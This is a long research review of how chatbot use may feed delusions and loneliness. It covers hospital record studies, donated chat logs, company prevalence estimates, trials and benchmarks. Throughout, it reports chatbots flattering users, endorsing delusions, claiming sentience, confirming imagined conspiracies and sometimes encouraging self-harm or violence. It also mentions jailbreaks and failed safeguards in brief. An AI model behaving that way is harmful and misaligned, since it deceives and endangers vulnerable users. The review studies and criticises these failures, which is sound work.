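Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, as the pace rose from about one case every four months to one a month. GPT-4o may have contributed, but the number of chatbot users was also growing, and from spring 2025 news coverage gave doctors a reason to ask about chatbot use. Clinicians named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 of the 28 cases. According to the published paper, the study's design can't establish causation.

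### Why the rates can't be taken at face value

Dividing cases by patients gives a rate for each study:

$$\text{Central Denmark: } \frac{38}{53{,}974} \approx 70 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

$$\text{Vanderbilt: } \frac{28}{215{,}712} \approx 13 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

The Danish rate is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Olsen's team counted any possible psychiatric harm, while the Vanderbilt team counted only worsened psychosis in patients with a psychotic diagnosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions gives a rate of about 20 per 100,000, compared with 13 at Vanderbilt. With so few cases, chance alone could explain that difference.

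The Vanderbilt figure also depends on what doctors happened to record. If chatbot use had made all 28 patients with delusions about AI worse, the rate would double to 26.

Neither rate measures incidence, the number of new cases in a given period among people at risk. Measuring incidence requires a consistent way of finding cases. Petrova (2026) explains in *AI and mental health* that Danish doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the study found patients who happened to mention one. Widukind Lenz had the same problem with thalidomide until he asked mothers about it by name. The Danish search terms were also narrow. A note that a patient "talks to an AI all night" would not have matched any of them.

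The notes probably leave out most chatbot use. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had any note that mentioned a chatbot, whether its effect was good or bad. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. The comparison is rough, because those surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, not psychiatric patients, and the Danish study period began three months before ChatGPT was released. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

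The denominators are also a problem, because they include patients who never used a chatbot. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used one, for example, the 38 cases would come from about 13,500 users, a rate of about 280 per 100,000 instead of 70.

The published rates are therefore probably minimums for the number of patients whose chatbot use *looked* harmful. They can't be treated as minimums for how many patients chatbots made ill, because some of the 38 Danish patients might have got worse anyway.

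Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is unconvincing because OpenAI's figure is five times as high and covers users in one week, whereas the Vanderbilt figure covers patients over more than three years.

### The wave that didn't come

John Torous, who specialises in treating psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news he expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic, but it never came. Østergaard thinks the problem is more common than most people realise. He told Aarhus University that his study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it missed any case that staff had not written down.

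These views can be reconciled. At the Danish rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one affected patient. If the true rate were five times as high, the psychiatrist would expect about two, still too few to call a wave. Searching the records of a whole region can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would notice.

But neither man's evidence can show how many cases are missed. A record search will find few cases if the harm is rare, but also if it is common and staff don't ask about chatbots. Torous's experience has the same weakness, unless his clinic asks every patient about them.

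Other clinicians report seeing more. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, says that many clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In January 2026 the New York Times published mostly negative accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). That many accounts are enough to show that the concern isn't confined to a few hospitals, but without a total number of patients to compare them with, they can't show how common the harm is.

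A small survey from the same winter did count the clinicians who had seen no cases. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated any cases in which a chatbot had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. Of the 93 who answered, 31 (33%) said yes and 62 said no. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the 31 as clinicians who had encountered someone "using AI for mental-health purposes", a much broader category that would include a patient who asked ChatGPT for breathing exercises. It also says that some of the 31 had encountered the person only through a close colleague.

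Even on the narrower reading, the harm could be rare although a third of clinicians reported it, because one such patient in a large caseload is enough for a clinician to answer yes. Members of a digital psychiatry society are also more likely than most clinicians to ask about chatbots. Only eight respondents called the "AI psychosis" phenomenon overblown, while 58 chose "misleading, but concerning".

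More than three-quarters of psychologists in a survey of over 1,200 said their patients discuss AI in therapy, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. These discussions include ordinary and helpful use, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs. But it does suggest that chatbots are nearly absent from the Danish notes more because of what staff asked and wrote down than because of what patients were doing.

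Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about chatbots whenever they assess new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, just as they ask about drugs, and record the answers in a form that others can pool. The number of recorded cases would jump once a hospital started asking, even if chatbots were harming no more patients than before. Researchers would therefore need to know when each hospital started.

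Hamilton Morrin has registered a search of anonymised records in London. According to the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, it will examine how often notes mention chatbots and which patients use them, and review a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use played a part. The search will help check the Danish and Vanderbilt results, but it will still depend on what staff chose to write down. López González describes a study planned by researchers in California that would partly avoid this problem by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

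## Conversation logs and company data

A chat log records word for word what a user was exposed to, a kind of record that drug safety has never had. A hospital note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT every night" leaves out what the chatbot wrote back. Reading a full log can also uncover new facts even in a well-known case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of Allan Brooks's chats and, according to Fortune (2025), found several that nobody had reported.

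### Nineteen donated logs

For their March 2026 study of 19 users, Moore and colleagues gathered logs through an online survey and the Human Line Project. Journalists referred some of the participants after looking into the events in those participants' chats. The logs contained 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. Two people supplied nearly half of the messages, and five supplied a single conversation each. Of the messages where the model was known, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

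The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot is sentient. Nobody could apply 28 codes to that many messages by hand, so they had Google's Gemini score how well each message fitted each code. Some of the results were:

| What the message did | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
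| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots combined, showed signs of delusion. The chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient in all but one of the logs.

The paper's main figure for sycophancy is less useful. It appears as "more than 80%" of chatbot messages in one place and "more than 70%" in another, and it includes messages that only restate what the user said, which good therapists also do.

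Gemini also applied codes too often. Three members of the team rated each of 560 messages, half of them chosen at random. In the random half, Gemini applied a code 49 times, but at least two of the three raters agreed with only 19 of those. The raters found 25 matches in all, so the percentages in the table may be too high.

For the most sensitive codes, two researchers checked every flagged message by hand. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. After such messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. They also confirmed 82 of 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7% of these. The share after which it encouraged violence is given as a third in most of the paper, but as 17% in one place.

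After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who already planned to talk for a long time may have been more affectionate.

The study's biggest limitation is that it has no comparison group. Everyone in the sample reported harm, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Somebody who spends 300 hours writing a fantasy novel with GPT-4o might get just as much praise and come to no harm. To find out which chatbot behaviours are associated with harm, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. Those users have little reason to donate their chats, but the company that runs the chatbot already has copies.

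### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had such logs when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it wasn't looking for delusions in them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails in March 2025, a month before the update. Users wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

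The small trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. Users liked the version OpenAI chose and were more likely to come back to it daily. The testers who felt this version was slightly off worked on ChatGPT's tone. They thought it flattered users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours or days. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the chatbot gave "absurd, unearned praise" and called people divine. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

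OpenAI said its automated tests hadn't been broad or deep enough to catch the problem, and that the A/B test hadn't tracked the right signals. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, so OpenAI was better prepared for jailbreaks than for a chatbot that agreed too readily with ordinary users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries say was also among those Altman called "too sycophant-y". Brooks's delusion began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. So the few days in April can't explain all of that spring's cases, and the weeks after the rollback aren't a clean comparison.

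Assuming OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, the A/B test could have been much better evidence of cause if the company had counted signs of delusion as well as return visits. But the test would have needed to be very large. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 100,000 people on each version, that would be about 70 in each group, and a 20% increase on one version would mean only 14 more, which could easily be chance. With ten million on each version, chance could not plausibly explain the same increase.

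### How OpenAI got 0.07%

The rate of 7 in 10,000 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations that fitted. Its safety team applied this to a statistical sample of chats from after the release of GPT-5 in August. At 800 million weekly users, the estimates work out as follows:

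| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The rows also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and tells ChatGPT about his voices might belong in the first row even if it gives him excellent advice. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the figure doesn't distinguish psychosis from AI-associated delusions, and that nobody outside OpenAI has validated it.

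OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially". It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. This is easiest to see with numbers. Let $\pi$ be the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, $s$ the share of those users whom the system catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

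$$s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

Here are two invented systems, each checking a million users:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really have signs | 100 (0.01%) | 1,400 (0.14%) |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 600 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 690 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |

System A wrongly flags only 0.06% of unaffected users, but that group is so large that the false positives outnumber the real cases by more than six to one. System B flags no unaffected users but misses half of the real cases. Both would produce an estimate of 0.07%, although the true rate is 14 times as high in the second case.

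False alarms can also keep a company from noticing that a problem has shrunk or grown. If the number of affected users in system A's population fell from 100 to 50, the total flagged would fall only from 690 to 645. If the number doubled to 200, the total would rise only modestly.

Checking flagged users by hand would help a lot. A psychiatrist who reviewed 100 users flagged by system A would find about 13 real cases, while all 100 flagged by system B would be real. Missed cases are harder to measure, because even with system B only about one in every 1,400 unflagged users is a real case. OpenAI's announcement gives neither its system's error rates nor the sample size, so outsiders can't tell whether the system is more like A or B.

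Moore's study had this kind of error. Gemini wrongly flagged 51 messages for violent thoughts. These were a tiny fraction of the messages the 19 users wrote, but 38% of the messages Gemini flagged. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary conversations, where violent thoughts are presumably rarer.

### An accidental match with Denmark

The Danish study's 38 cases among 53,974 psychiatric patients also come to 0.07%, but this does not confirm OpenAI's figure. OpenAI counted people who seemed ill in a single week, whatever the cause, while the Danish team counted patients whom a chatbot might have harmed over nearly three years.

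The two percentages can't measure the same thing, because if they did, psychiatric patients would be no more likely than the average ChatGPT user to show signs of psychosis or mania.

### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

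The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). According to Anthropic, the potential to distort value judgments was severe in about 1 in 2,100, and the potential to distort actions in about 1 in 6,000. In one group of conversations, Claude told users that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

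These ratings describe a conversation's possible effects. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that such effects had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief. For reality distortion, they found these signs in 0.048% of conversations, roughly 720 in the sample. They consider this a minimum, since people may act on a belief without telling Claude.

But the 0.076% is a share of conversations, not people, and the "severe" category includes made-up information as well as confirmed delusions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude agrees, without caveats, that a user has a rare disease. The figure is therefore not a rate of delusions, and its closeness to OpenAI's 0.07% is another coincidence.

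The rating system's accuracy is also hard to judge. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". For reality distortion, the system rated about five times as many conversations moderate as severe. If it mistakenly rated one in ten of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of its severe ratings.

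Privacy rules limited the study to examining conversations one at a time. Moore's participants averaged about 250 conversations each, and a delusion that built up over that many short chats might not look severe in any one of them.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. These ratings may be the most useful result, because a company that relies on thumbs-down ratings to find harm will tend to miss delusions, and one that trains on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may encourage them.

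The share of user-rated chats with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, and the company couldn't check the trend in ordinary chats because it keeps them for only a limited time.

### When only the seller has the full record

Companies have a stake in these numbers. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a figure that let journalists estimate the number of people involved at 560,000. But the same announcement called such conversations "extremely rare" and said that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65–80% fewer bad responses. On one set of hard mental health conversations, the new version scored 92%, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The old version was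 therefore bound to score poorly, so the gap overstates the improvement in everyday use.

The company also decides what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has models read real chats in which the user's mood gets worse and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these chats. This is a good way to find problems nobody thought to test for, and outsiders can't do it. But it would probably miss someone like Brooks in the middle of his delusion, because he was excited.

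A company can have the data and still fail to read it in time or act on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. After an early study of heavy users, OpenAI's researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea made no progress for months, according to the copy of the Times investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website.

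Later releases contain more about how chatbots respond than about how many users are unwell. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many showed signs of psychosis or mania. In September, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a set of test conversations.

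In August 2026 the evaluation group Transluce released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, based on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also published a template of the legal agreements it had signed with the companies. The dataset and template give outsiders more than they had before, but the companies still control access to the underlying chats. Wider access would require addressing users' privacy as well as the companies' reluctance.

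If a user writes about a secret mission every night for a month and then stops, even researchers with complete access to the logs can't tell from them whether the user recovered, switched to another chatbot or went into hospital.

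## Surveys, trials and simulated conversations

Chat logs don't show how users are doing after they stop typing, so researchers use surveys and trials to ask them. These methods also let researchers choose whom to study, instead of depending on people who post online, sue or go to a hospital. Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to a deluded user by sending it simulated conversations, without putting a patient at risk.

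### Lonely users

Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. The 33% may therefore not hold for young people in general.

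Loneliness may well have come before the use of AI companions. Suppose 30% of young people are lonely, and 45% of them try an AI companion, compared with 28% of everyone else. About 33% of all young people would then use one, as in the survey. Among users, 41% would be lonely, compared with 25% of non-users, even if the companions had made nobody more or less lonely. This is plausible because six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't show which came first, or whether something else explains both.

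Surveys can be more informative when they follow the same people over time. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and those still heavily engaged a year later tended to have lower well-being and spend less time with people in person. But heavy early use had no direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for how people felt at the start and how much they were using the app at the end.

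The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it partly shares the problem with Gallup's survey. A user who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to the chatbot as a result. The indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and 63% of the original users were missing from the second survey.

Loneliness and chatbot use could each contribute to the other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could then isolate them further. To separate these effects, someone other than the user has to decide who uses the chatbot.

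### What the trials randomised

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups should start out about equally lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

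Only the differences between those groups are randomised evidence, and they were small. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but also slightly less dependent. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for daily use, which the voices had increased. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bring back the kind of bias that randomisation removes.

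The trial's most worrying result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This comparison was not randomised, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for the same reason.

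Across the trial as a whole, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and the season could explain both changes. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas Micky Small was spending more than ten hours a day.

A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people who weren't using a chatbot. It assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

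Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for a single day. They enforced this by blocking more than thirty products. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group socialized more in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group's mood and general well-being didn't measurably change.

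The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, at 0.16 standard deviations. But by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group had stopped answering, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, which could have affected how they described their social lives.

In this trial, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so it didn't test companion chatbots. To join, people also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to a chatbot to give it up.

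### Where surveys and trials disagree

Surveys have repeatedly found that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier. In trials, assigning people a chatbot has had little effect on their loneliness, and taking one away has reduced it slightly. Zhao and colleagues also found that the heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than other users did. If time spent with a chatbot caused loneliness, as the MIT and OpenAI correlation might suggest, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, but account age, like daily use, was not randomly assigned.

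Much of the link between loneliness and chatbot use in the surveys probably comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots, with a small effect from use itself. But the trials lasted only weeks, and most of their participants were unlike the users people worry about. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. All of these trials could have missed a dependence that takes a year to develop in someone who was already isolated.

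### Experiments on sycophancy

Researchers can also give every participant a chatbot and randomise how agreeable it is. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) extended this to three weeks. Cheng worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent. The team assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared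 with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent just as much time with other people, but they had become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

We can attribute these differences to sycophancy more confidently than anything in the surveys, because the chatbots had the same instructions on tone and format and differed only in how they treated the user's views. But the differences were small and not all in the same direction. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or see that person's side less. This seems at odds with the *Science* result, though blaming someone else is not quite the same as overlooking one's own part.

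When 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbot styles, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. OpenAI had a similar result in April 2025, when users in its A/B test liked the more flattering GPT-4o.

These experiments show that agreement can shift ordinary people's feelings about their relationships within weeks. That makes a larger effect on a vulnerable user more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one, and none of the experiments measured delusions.

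### Testing the chatbot without a patient

Elaine Shen and colleagues sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis, such as suspicious or grandiose remarks, and 79 ordinary statements of similar length and wording. Two clinicians independently rated how appropriate the 474 replies were. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the free version's odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones. For GPT-5 Auto, a paid version, the odds were nine times as high.

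When the odds of a poor reply are 43 times as high, the share of poor replies rises by a smaller factor. If 3% of replies to ordinary prompts fell short, multiplying the odds by 43 would raise the share to about 57% for psychotic prompts, which is 19 times as high. Multiplying the odds by nine would raise it to about 22%. The clinicians had to read each prompt to judge the reply, so they could tell which prompts were psychotic. Each test was also a single message, whereas Allan Brooks's delusion grew over three weeks.

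*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations in which an imaginary user gradually becomes deluded over 12 messages and then proposes something harmful. Each story has two versions, one that states the delusion and the harmful plan openly and one that disguises them as reasonable requests. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored each reply from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (endorses or builds on it).

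The eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, GPT-5 scored 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. Replies were worse when the script disguised the delusion. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help. One weakness of the script is that the imaginary user gets worse on schedule, even after a reply that might have made a real person stop and think.

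In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances, and ran them on four models. A smaller version of GPT-5 classified 37% of the rated replies as making matters worse. GPT-5 itself generated the scenarios and was one of the four models tested, so the figure depends heavily on AI at every stage. They gave the judging model each reply without the earlier conversation, although they argue that these harms build up over many messages.

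### Did newer models improve?

DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, uses logs from 18 real people instead of invented users. It has 677 conversation histories of up to 20 messages. Some are repeated to test more than one behaviour, so 589 are unique. A model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and generates the next reply. The researchers then replace that reply with the original chatbot's and move on to the user's next message.

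These are some of the results, as shares of each model's replies in the passages chosen for that behaviour:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
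| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

On the first two measures, OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then much better by GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Results from Shen's prompts and psychosis-bench also suggest improvement after GPT-4o, and agreement among three different methods is more convincing than a result from any one of them. Google's record is mixed, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but among the company's smaller models the rate rose from 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 61.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

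The researchers deliberately picked harmful passages, so the percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Model judges did the scoring, and in earlier checks they matched the majority of human raters just under 80% of the time.

But the test may understate how often models fail people deep in a delusion. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The logs averaged about 20,000 messages per person, and the test leaves out the memory features that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. The test also can't show whether a better reply would have helped. If GPT-5.4 tells the user that the secret mission isn't real, the next message is still the one the user wrote after GPT-4o had encouraged them.

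### How large would a trial have to be?

Simulations show what a chatbot writes, and trials have shown how chatbots affect loneliness and satisfaction. Neither has measured whether chatbots cause psychosis. A trial could in principle, but psychosis is too rare for the trials run so far to detect an effect.

Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people develop psychosis in a year without a chatbot, and that heavy use harms one more, making it 3 in 10,000. Call these rates $p_0$ and $p_1$. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

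$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real. With these rates,

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.0005}{0.0001^2} \approx 392{,}000 .$$

The trial would need about 784,000 people for a year, roughly 800 times as many as the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial had. If 29% dropped out, as in the AI deactivation study, it would have to recruit about 1.1 million. People who became psychotic would probably be among the most likely to drop out, so the trial could still miss the harm.

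A study would have to follow so many users because some of them would develop the condition even without chatbots. If chatbots caused a condition that never occurred otherwise, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 users, following 30,000 users would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Recruiting people at high risk of psychosis would allow a smaller trial, but no ethics committee should let researchers assign such people to a chatbot suspected of making them ill. Researchers could ethically recruit patients with a psychotic illness who already use chatbots heavily, and help half of them cut down. If 30% of these patients normally relapsed within a year and cutting down reduced that to 20%, the same formula gives about 290 people per group, or 580 in all. A few large clinics could manage that. The trial would test whether chatbots make an existing psychotic illness worse, but not whether they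 can cause a first episode in someone who was well.

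## Where the time went and what would shorten the delay

For delusions, most of the delay came before anyone described the problem in public. For companion apps it came afterwards, and for jailbreaks there was very little. These are the earliest known dates, several of them approximate:

| Event | Delusions | Dependence on companion apps | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2017 (Replika) | November 2022 (ChatGPT) |
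| Earliest known harm | 2023 | Late 2020 | December 2022 |
| First public post | April 2025 | Late 2020 | December 2022 |
| First major news report | May 2025 | Early 2023 | By February 2023 |
| First case report or equivalent | Late 2025 | October 2024 (the Setzer lawsuit) | December 2022 (a prompt anyone could re-run) |
| First systematic study | November 2025 | December 2022 | Spring 2023 |
| First company or official action | August 2025 | February 2023 | March 2023 |

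"Harm" in the last column means a failed safeguard, because nobody has dated the first injury from a jailbreak. The bottom row also includes different kinds of action. In August 2025 OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023. In March 2023 OpenAI only acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

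The intervals, in months, are roughly as follows. A negative number means that the later event in the chain came first.

| Interval | Delusions | Companion apps | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to post | 16 to 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Post to news report | Under 1 | 26 | 2 |
| News report to case report | 6 | 20 | −2 |
| Case report to study | 0 | −22 | 5 |
| Study to action | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Harm to action | 19 to 31 | 26 | 3 |

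For delusions, the longest delay was between the first harm and the first post. For companion apps, it was the roughly two years when users posted about their distress and the press took little notice. Researchers were slow too. Laestadius and colleagues collected their Replika posts in April 2021 and published their paper 20 months later. For jailbreaks, the longest delay was about five months, and OpenAI had acknowledged the problem before those five months were over.

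The date of the first delusion is the least certain because it rests on one woman's memory of when her husband changed. Hospital records make it plausible, though, since clinicians at Vanderbilt had noted four cases of psychosis worsened by a chatbot before May 2024. The man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 may be an earlier case. If he counts, more than three years passed between the first harm and the post, and the harm began before ChatGPT was released.

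The zero for companion apps is misleading because the posts are the only evidence of when the harm began. Someone who became dependent on Replika in 2018 and told nobody would not appear in the table. Using Italy's order as the end point is also generous, since the order cited risks to children. The Federal Trade Commission asked its questions about companion-like chatbots in September 2025, nearly five years after the Replika posts.

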